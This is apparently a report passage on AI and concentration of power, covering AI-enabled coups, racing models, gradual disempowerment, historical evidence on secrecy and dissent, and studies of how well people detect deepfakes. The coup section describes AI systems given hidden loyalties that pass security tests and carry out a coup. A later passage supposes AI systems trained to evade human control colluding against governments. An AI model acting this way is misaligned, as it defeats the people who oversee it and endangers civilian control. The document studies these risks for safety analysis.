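Separate institutions can also depend on the same party for the power to act on an objection. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of armed forces, draws on research showing that rulers sometimes divide their forces so that no one commander can stage a coup. The paper argues that dividing control of computing in the same way helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. One could check this by listing each way to recover from a mistake, such as a court order, a backup supplier or a manual procedure, along with everyone who could block it. If the same cloud provider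 could block all of them, it could prevent recovery even though power is formally divided.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

The case against concentrated power starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power even in established democracies. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

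A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where a head of state might press for autonomous weapons that obey his orders even when they are illegal. Once AI systems could also do the work of strikers and officials, a general strike would no longer put pressure on him.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might direct AI staff to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. If a government later put those models into its military robots, they could pass every security test and still carry out a coup. One compromised model could produce a disloyal workforce, whereas a spy agency has to recruit agents one by one.

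The third route is exclusive access. Officials or executives might be the only people with an AI that is superhuman at persuasion or hacking, and might use it to gain more and more power until they could seize the rest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to a company's next system. Outsiders might not know the system existed.

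Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for each route. Companies and governments should agree on rules for legitimate use, including a rule that AI systems follow the law. Auditors should check models for secret loyalties. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same research, adds that auditors should also examine the training data and code, and that a company's security has to hold against its own senior executives. To prevent exclusive access, companies should share their best capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider, although by the logic of the five judges this helps only if the providers' models don't share the same flaw.

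No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that is extremely capable and reliably obedient. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that would-be dictators may hesitate to use AI they don't trust, since it could turn on them too. Mature democracies almost never have coups. But a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces to stay in their barracks, so a plotter may not need to automate an entire army.

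Claude Mythos, a recent model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for public release, gives this part of the argument some support. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that the model reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. Anthropic responded by strengthening the cyber defences of critical organisations before wider deployment. That seems sensible, but somebody had to decide which organisations were critical, and access was exclusive for a time.

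The remedies can also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Hadshar, interviewed by Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature with its own systems could check what the executive's systems recommend instead of relying on the executive's account.

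### An estimate of 23%

Forethought's newsletter published a detailed estimate of this risk in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by an author who posts as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both conditions hold should put this danger at about 11.5%, plus whatever chance they see of such a concentration happening in other ways. The estimate combines the author's gut judgements with a simple model whose inputs are also gut judgements, and the ranges around it are wide. It is best read as one informed person's view, set out clearly enough that others can dispute its parts.

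Most of the risk involves heads of government. The author thinks the most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points of the total, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the threat coming and has the means to stop it.

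If that is right, some popular remedies address the smaller danger. Nationalising the leading company would end the risk from its chief executive but put a head of government in charge of the most capable AI. Efforts to block one of the large routes can also open the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should keep advanced chips from autocracies and use AI to defend themselves. He would forbid democratic governments to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and he counts AI companies among the possible threats. His plan would make it harder for an autocracy to win. It would also bring democratic leaders and AI companies closer together, so the plan depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce the prohibitions.

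### The case for wide access

Some writers would avoid the problem by making sure that nobody has an AI much more powerful than everyone else's. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, contrasts two futures. In the "Singleton" future, safety comes from one extremely powerful AI, built by trustworthy people who happened to be first. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and people are safe because they can check and resist one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future, as with the printing press and the internet, but he prefers it because some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too few people having too much power.

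Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, similarly argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of AI development would leave the most powerful models with the few organisations allowed to build them. He warned that this could reverse gains societies have made since the Enlightenment. Licensing also does nothing to restrain the licence holders, who may be the greatest concern.

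In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means favouring technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, rather than speeding up everything equally. His examples include better protection against airborne disease, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. Where defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves without a powerful protector. This approach comes closer than simple openness to dealing with the unilateralist's curse, because it is meant to reduce the damage when someone eventually does the harmful thing.

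The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to change most of the economy because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads, and that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw affects everyone at once. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing many institutions to absorb shocks and recover. The third column of the table above gives figures that illustrate their point about dependence.

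Their timescale is most open to doubt. The rapid automation of research at Anthropic is weak evidence of how fast hospitals or courts will change, but the arguments about runaway advantage concern what happens inside AI companies.

Wide access could also strengthen objections. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Such checks now take time and expertise, which gives experts and officials an advantage over everyone else. A model good enough to read voting records would be sufficient for this, even if it weren't the most capable one, and it would be unlikely to help much with making a weapon.

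### Misuse, racing and dependence

The most direct argument against wide access to advanced AI is that some people would use it to kill. A commenter on Naam's essay makes the point sarcastically, asking readers to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. 80,000 Hours, which mostly argues against concentration, accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. When power is distributed, checks and balances work against people who fear retaliation, but less well against someone who releases a virus anonymously or does not expect to survive.

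Competition between developers creates another danger, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

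If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader's safety were above that level, the team behind would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If e falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

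The formula supports concentration up to a point, since a team with a large lead can take more care. But reducing enmity between teams works just as well and leaves several developers in place. Rivals might agree to share profits, for instance, or promise not to use AI against one another. In the model, teams can also become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities, which is a problem for advocates of openness. The model's main weakness is its assumption that safety work always slows a team down. Customers and armies want systems that work as intended, so some safety work should help a team win.

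The benefits of having a single developer arrive only after one developer has beaten the others. 80,000 Hours warns that, until then, the struggle to win could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful actors more willing to take risks.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, questions whether distributed power would stay distributed. AI can discover so many software flaws that people already need AI to find and patch them quickly enough. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and eventually war, until every country depends on AI to protect it from other countries' AI. Developers will probably have trained all these systems in similar ways. If the training taught them to evade human control, the American and Chinese military systems would share that motive as well as their mistakes, and might cooperate against both governments.

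Cotra also worries that small leads could become enormous. The top companies have been within a few months of one another, but a lead of that length would matter far more if AI were rapidly improving AI. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. If a rival followed the same path three months behind, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at the start, when a doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 15 times as good after 17 months. Governments might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection from that same AI.

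Keeping several companies about equally capable would prevent this, but Cotra thinks that would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race leaves less room for safety. She prefers two rules that would require companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would need to verify compliance with both. The first rule limits secret advantages, but a company would also have to stop using any model that is too dangerous to sell. That may be good, though a company with a rival close behind would strongly resist it.

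### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Naam puts it on those who would restrict access, and asks them for extremely strong evidence rather than hypotheticals. He thinks a century of history already provides evidence that strong for the danger of concentrated power. Advocates of restriction reply that some evidence would arrive too late, because the first clear proof that a technology lets one person destroy a city may be the destruction of a city.

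History is less useful than Naam suggests for judging whether concentrated or distributed power is more dangerous now. It shows that unchecked rulers commit atrocities (80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people) and that open societies coped with the printing press. But no earlier society gave everyone a technology that could both cause mass death and do its owner's work, so past cases can't settle the question.

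Some of the disagreement is empirical, such as whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same AI. If they can, Buterin and Naam have a strong case, but if they keep losing ground, restriction looks better. The answer may vary by field. Defenders can respond faster in cybersecurity than in biology, so a society might reasonably share hacking tools widely with defenders but tightly control tools for designing biological viruses.

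Another piece of evidence is how the capability gap between the leading developer and the rest changes as AI takes over more research. A steady gap of a few months would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, while a widening gap would support Cotra and Forethought. Outsiders can track the gap only if companies disclose what their internal models can do, so both sides have a reason to want disclosure.

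### When institutions no longer need people

Both camps assume that dispersed power restrains the powerful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this may stop being true, even without a coup or a rebellious AI. It claims that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in one role after another, institutions can grow without looking after people.

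Tax is the clearest example. A government that depends on wages for its revenue loses money when its citizens are sick, uneducated or on strike. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, it would lose more by annoying the companies than by neglecting its citizens. Citizens might still have the vote, but officials would have less reason to care about anything else citizens did.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to find their loss of influence hard to stop even if they notice it. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and each success would make the next one easier. Managers and officials who insisted on keeping people involved would lose out to rivals who didn't. The loss could eventually be irreversible, a form of lock-in that nobody chose.

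This is a problem for advocates of plural AI, because in this case competition causes the harm. A thousand firms under pressure to cut costs may replace their workers faster than a monopolist would. Spreading AI among more owners would not remove that pressure, and breaking up the largest AI company under antitrust law might add to it. In the example of the five judges, each judge still has a formal vote, but the others no longer lose anything by ignoring it.

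One reply is that people with power usually resist losing it, and in a democracy these people include voters, the press and civil society. 80,000 Hours thinks ordinary politics might be enough to redistribute the gains from automation, provided people can tell what is happening. Governments already support many citizens who don't work, such as pensioners. This is only partly reassuring, because today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves and so have a reason to support pensions.

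Oil states provide a rough comparison. Governments funded by oil need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are autocratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. This suggests that governments can stay responsive for reasons other than economic dependence on their citizens, and that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. But Norwegians went on working, and their government still needed soldiers and civil servants, so the comparison doesn't test the extreme case in which a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

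AI might also make citizens better at defending their interests, as Page hopes, by telling them early that their influence is shrinking and helping them to organise. That depends heavily on who controls the advice. 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked. If most voters consult the same two or three advisers, millions of people could raise objections separately and still overlook the same problems.

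## Historical evidence on secrecy, scientific exchange and dissent

Several of these arguments assume that mistakes last longer when people can't read one another's work or criticise those in charge. Wars and governments have occasionally cut people off from information suddenly, and some groups much more than others. Economists treat such events as natural experiments, which provide some tests of this assumption. If two groups were similar beforehand and the event isolated only one of them, the later difference between them is an estimate of the effect of isolation.

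### Science without foreign journals

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the break using the stamps Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. Before the war, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach the library, and in 1917 it took about 500. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926 to punish them for helping the war effort.

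The share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp soon fell by about 85% relative to the share going to work from home. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, so ignorance of the newer work explains the drop better than hostility does.

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to measure how this ignorance affected their output. They compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with fields that had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to the future enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For Italian physicists, who depended heavily on German work, the implied fall was 55% relative to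 a field that relied only on leading research from home.

Losing access to the top 1% of foreign research, ranked by citations to date, reduced scientists' output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%, given equal reliance on each. The most productive scientists also lost the most. If this pattern holds generally, the number of papers a field publishes is a poor measure of its openness, since withholding a few important ones could cause much of the harm.

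War disrupts science in other ways too, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they adjusted for war deaths. The evidence is weaker because scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much, and the main estimates can't reliably distinguish the two losses. But even journals from friendly countries arrived late, with *Nature* taking 27 days to reach Harvard during the war instead of 10.

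Ending the boycott did not restore the lost work. By 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the fields that had relied on enemy research had still not regained their relative position.

None of this measures how long errors survived. A field that publishes a third fewer papers probably catches fewer mistakes, but nobody has counted them. Isolation may also have made scientists less likely to share the same mistakes, although it gave them less chance to find each other's. The titles of papers in the two camps became less alike after 1914, which suggests that researchers were pursuing different questions.

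### Eleven thousand secret patents

Governments also impose secrecy on their own inventors. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, with penalties of up to two years in prison. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of them on 30 November 1945.

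Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this abrupt end to study the effects of secrecy. He relied on differences in how long inventions stayed secret, which might have been five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945. He compared the secret inventions from each year with public patents of the same type and year. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions, which would have attracted more follow-up work anyway.

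Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed and left public showed no such pattern, so secrecy is the likely cause. Companies inside the programme showed no effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share their secrets. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years later, then faded as other inventors caught up. However, companies that received many secrecy orders were still less likely to patent in the same fields in the late 1950s. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-up work is missing from the data.

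The policy also seems to have kept the inventions secret, as intended. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that they spread through other patents and books only after 1945. He can't say whether the secrecy was worth the lost research, since nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions.

The procedure itself was hard to correct. Four agencies reviewed applications, and any one could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. As in the unilateralist's curse, one reviewer's judgement could decide the outcome, but here it was the most cautious reviewer's. Gross quotes a 1945 account of the officials' "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in force. Inventors had no right of appeal. Congress partly corrected this in 1951 by giving inventors that right and limiting each order to a year unless an agency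 renewed it.

### Newspapers and failed harvests

Access to information helps people notice a mistake, but correcting it also requires someone in power to respond. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that India had avoided famine since independence partly because its newspapers forced governments to acknowledge the facts. China, which had no free press, suffered a famine from 1958 to 1961 that killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that a free press prevents famine.

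Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, examined whether the amount of food that 16 Indian state governments distributed when harvests failed between 1958 and 1992 depended on newspaper circulation. In a state with median circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% increase in public food distribution, compared with 2.28% in a state at the 75th percentile. Spending on flood relief followed the same pattern. Richer states were no more active than poorer ones.

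Newspapers in local languages accounted for the effect, while papers in English and Hindi made no detectable difference. If general social progress, such as better education, had produced both more newspaper readers and better government, the effect should have appeared for all of these papers. Local-language papers were also the most likely to report a local crop failure to the people it affected.

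As a further check, Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, and the estimated effect of circulation on relief grew. This method is valid only if ownership affects relief solely through circulation, which is debatable because states where political parties own more newspapers may differ in other political ways.

Governments also responded more strongly where turnout was high and the parties were closely matched. Objections seem to work best when officials have something to lose by ignoring them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will weaken this kind of dependence. The study is less informative about unfamiliar dangers. Reporters and voters can recognise a failed harvest and know what the government should do about it, but they might not recognise a dangerous flaw in an AI system.

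### Who uncovers fraud

Corporate fraud is a closer parallel to the problem of AI companies, because insiders know things that outsiders don't. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

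The official watchdogs uncovered only a small share of the cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, found 7% and auditors found 10%. Employees found 17%, the media 13%, and regulators from outside finance another 13%. Journalists mattered more in the largest cases. No single kind of actor found more than a fifth, which supports the argument for having several independent parties able to object. Many of the most useful actors came across the evidence in their ordinary work and had no formal duty to look for it.

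Employees often suffered for speaking up. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, pushed out or moved to significantly different duties. Many said they wouldn't speak up again.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Americans who expose fraud against the government can claim between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are most common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, although the result held after adjusting for some of them. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, which matters for anyone drafting whistleblower laws for AI. A new auditing standard introduced the same year seems to have been more successful, as the auditors' share of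 cases rose from 6% to 24%.

All these figures cover only frauds that were discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates how many stay hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients faced unusually close scrutiny. The extra misconduct this uncovered implies that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. The estimate ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of misconduct.

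This is a rare measurement of the first step of correction, noticing the mistake. If the chance of noticing is one in three and the other three steps in the earlier worked example stay at 0.8, the chance of undoing a mistake is about 17%, which is too low to make reversibility worthwhile. However, people who commit fraud try to hide it, so honest mistakes may be easier to find.

### A known flaw at Chernobyl

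At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Chernobyl's fourth reactor pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising dangerously fast, and the reactor soon exploded.

The shutdown itself may have contributed. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it displaced, so a rod coming down from its highest position could briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core. Engineers call this the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

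Soviet specialists had known about the effect for years. ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, lists warning signs at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. Specialists recognised the problem's importance at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody took countermeasures. A Soviet letter about the Ignalina tests, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl published in translation, mentions that slightly smaller effects had appeared during tests of Chernobyl's third reactor and of its fourth, which later exploded.

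The operators had a rule that would have protected them, but they did not know the reason for it. They had to shut the reactor down if the control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15, and at the time of the accident the figure was about seven. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge that night, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to help them control how power was distributed through the core. They did not know that breaking it could make the shutdown button dangerous. A Soviet court had sent Dyatlov to prison for his part in the accident, so he had reason to blame the designers.

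Outside experts later moved towards his view. In 1986 a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly blamed the operators. The group's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), put more weight on the reactor's design after further information had come out. Withholding information had delayed both a proper diagnosis of the accident and the repair of the design flaw.

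How much the rods contributed remains uncertain. According to ATOMICA, calculations at three institutes could not fully reproduce the power surge, and one analysis found that the surge required about 1.3 "dollars" of added reactivity (at one dollar, a reactor's power can rise uncontrollably almost instantly). Lowering 24 emergency rods in the Ignalina tests had added only 0.03 dollars. The test results help explain why specialists might have thought the problem minor, but they do not show that the rods were harmless, because the effect is much stronger when few rods are in the core.

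Secrecy was only part of the failure. The officials who received the Ignalina letter knew about the flaw in the rods, unlike the operators, and did not fix it. A fix was feasible, since engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type after the accident. If the operators had also known about the flaw, they could have made up for the officials' inaction by refusing to run the reactor with so few rods in place.

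### The graphite measurements

Before the Second World War, physicists worried that openness would help Germany build an atomic bomb. In March 1939 Leo Szilard and Edward Teller urged Enrico Fermi to hold back new results on nuclear fission. Fermi disagreed but accepted that the majority was against him. Within days they learned that a French team had published similar results, and Fermi saw no further point in silence. One group's decision to publish had determined the outcome for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*, self-censorship among physicists took more than another year to become fairly complete.

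A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while heavy water, the main alternative, was scarce. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that in the spring of 1940 Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson made better measurements of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The result was encouraging, but George Pegram, who led the work at Columbia University, thought they should not publish it, and they kept it secret.

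In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. In the usual telling, they had overlooked air between the graphite blocks and traces of boron, a strong neutron absorber. Germany pursued heavy water instead and never built a working reactor. Also in January 1941, the National Bureau of Standards (1941) wrote to Szilard about removing boron from graphite. If Fermi's team had published its result, Bothe would have had a good reason to look for a mistake in his own.

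On this account, secrecy preserved an error and made the world safer, but it may deserve less credit than that. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by a team led by Patrick Park at Princeton, argues that Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered and really was unsuitable. The Americans' decisive advantage was a supply of very pure petroleum coke, from which manufacturers could make better graphite. The Germans would have learned from publication that good graphite was possible, but it would not have given them the raw material.

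Germans also knew about the boron problem. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle wrote a report on detecting boron in carbon in April 1941, only months after Bothe's test. The cost of purer graphite may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than ignorance of the boron problem.

Withholding the result was still a sensible precaution, since the physicists could not know in 1940 what materials Germany would have. But secrecy helped mistakes go uncorrected on both sides. Park and his colleagues found that American and German scientists used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their wartime measurements less accurate. The Americans succeeded anyway, probably because they tested larger and larger assemblies of the actual materials and did not have to rely on that value.

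### The bird flu papers

The most direct precedent for restricting dangerous research in peacetime is a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams wanted to learn whether the wild virus could evolve to cause a pandemic, and which mutations to watch for.

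Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board feared the papers could help someone start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

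Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Nobody had a workable system for sending the details only to people with a legitimate need, and copies were already circulating. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual full publication. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

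The board was able to correct its advice because it had asked for a restriction that it could later drop, whereas publication would have been final. But the review started too late to control the greatest danger, the escape of a modified virus from a laboratory. The viruses already existed, and one could have escaped whatever the journals decided. A review before the experiments could have considered whether to make the viruses at all.

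Nobody is known to have misused the papers, though with so rare a danger that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

### How far the history applies to AI

Most of these studies did not measure the correction of dangerous mistakes. Iaria and colleagues counted papers, Gross counted patents and citations, and Besley and Burgess measured relief after visible disasters. The studies make it plausible that secrecy slows correction and that a free press speeds it up, but they don't show by how much. A direct test would record how long serious faults survive in open and closed organisations. The fraud research comes closest, but it estimates only how many frauds people find.

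The finding about the top 1% of research probably matters for AI, because the results that frontier companies have most reason to keep secret may be the ones outsiders most need. But AI researchers today are much less isolated than scientists were in 1917, because they change employers and can often test an idea within days of hearing about it. This also makes secrets harder to keep and shortens the head start they provide. However, Bostrom has argued in an analysis of openness in AI that sharing advances can intensify a race between developers.

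The graphite case suggests that the danger of publishing information depends partly on what else a reader would need to use it. A paper on how to train a frontier model is of limited use to someone without enormous computing power, much as Fermi's measurement would have been to a country without pure graphite. The weights of a trained model can be used with far less computing power, because the training is already done. A society might therefore publish many training methods while restricting some weights, although publishing the methods becomes less safe as computing gets cheaper.

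Chernobyl and the bird flu dispute support different policies because the information carried different risks. Telling operators that their shutdown button could be dangerous would not have helped anyone build a weapon, whereas the flu papers described how to make a more dangerous virus. Many AI faults are like the one at Chernobyl. For example, a developer can tell a hospital that a model misreads certain scans without revealing anything harmful. But a description of how to get past a model's safeguards helps both the people repairing them and the people attacking them. In such cases, a developer can tell those who can fix the fault first and publish the details later, provided somebody outside the company can check that they fix it.

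## Experiments on recognising and labelling synthetic content

Anyone who reports a fault in an AI system needs evidence that other people will accept. Synthetic content can undermine that evidence because people may believe a fabricated item, such as a video of a car crash that never happened, or refuse to believe a genuine one. For example, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because the remarks could be deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings or images).

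Making people more suspicious protects them from fakes, but it also makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss. An experiment that shows people only fakes can't detect this harm, so the most useful experiments show both fake and genuine content.

### How well people recognise AI-made content

In a typical test of whether people can recognise synthetic content, half the items are genuine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The margin of error runs from 49% to 62%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Average accuracy was 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but none of these figures was clearly above 50%.

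*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found that people told real faces from deepfakes with 56.1% accuracy. This is only slightly better than guessing, even though the brain is specialised to process faces.

Much of this research used generators that are now out of date. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that people correctly identified 76% of AI-made images and 74% of real photographs. According to *What you see is not what you get anymore*, that study had 50,444 participants, so the result was reliable for the generators of its time. Almost everyone spotted the flaws in some of those images. In a later study, 104 adults caught 64% of AI-made images overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

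That later study is one of 30 from 2025 and early 2026 reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026). Ramos drew 34 accuracy estimates from them, and only eight were clearly above 50%. Those eight included all three estimates for voices but only two of the 24 for text. Many of the samples were tiny, though. One consisted of two poetry critics, who both identified an AI-written poem, and another of 17 readers of medical school applications, who were right 56% of the time. Ramos based his margins of error on the number of judges, so a study with eight judges would not count as clearly above chance even if they were right 80% of the time. His count therefore probably makes people look somewhat worse at recognising AI content than they are.

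The good results for voices are only partly reassuring, because noticing that a voice is artificial differs from noticing that it isn't the person it imitates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also cites one in which people mistook text from GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute chat.

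Video has changed fastest. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found 60% accuracy among 87 people, who identified 79% of the AI clips that animated a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. A different model animated the still images, so the gap may reflect the model rather than the technique. Participants also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

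A person's suspicions would be less useful in an ordinary social media feed than these scores suggest, because AI-made videos may be much rarer there than one in two. Suppose 50 videos out of 1,000 are AI-made, and a viewer correctly identifies 62.5% of each kind. The viewer will catch about 31 of the AI-made videos but wrongly suspect about 356 real ones, so only 8% of the suspected videos will be AI-made.

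People's confidence is a poor guide to who can recognise synthetic content. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores well on average, but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of their individual judgements were also more willing to share the videos. People who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. These are correlations, so it is unclear whether reducing overconfidence would reduce sharing.

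Groups can detect synthetic content much better than individuals. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of AI-generated speech, individual listeners' ratings would have ranked a fake clip as more suspicious than a genuine one about 74% of the time. Averaging many listeners' answers for each clip raised the figure to about 95%. But averaging helps only if people make different mistakes. With faces, one study found that it helped and another found no benefit. AI-made faces tend to look more average and familiar than real ones, which may mislead most people in the same way.

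People can also share clues, which averaging doesn't allow. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where members discuss suspicious items together.

### Training and warnings

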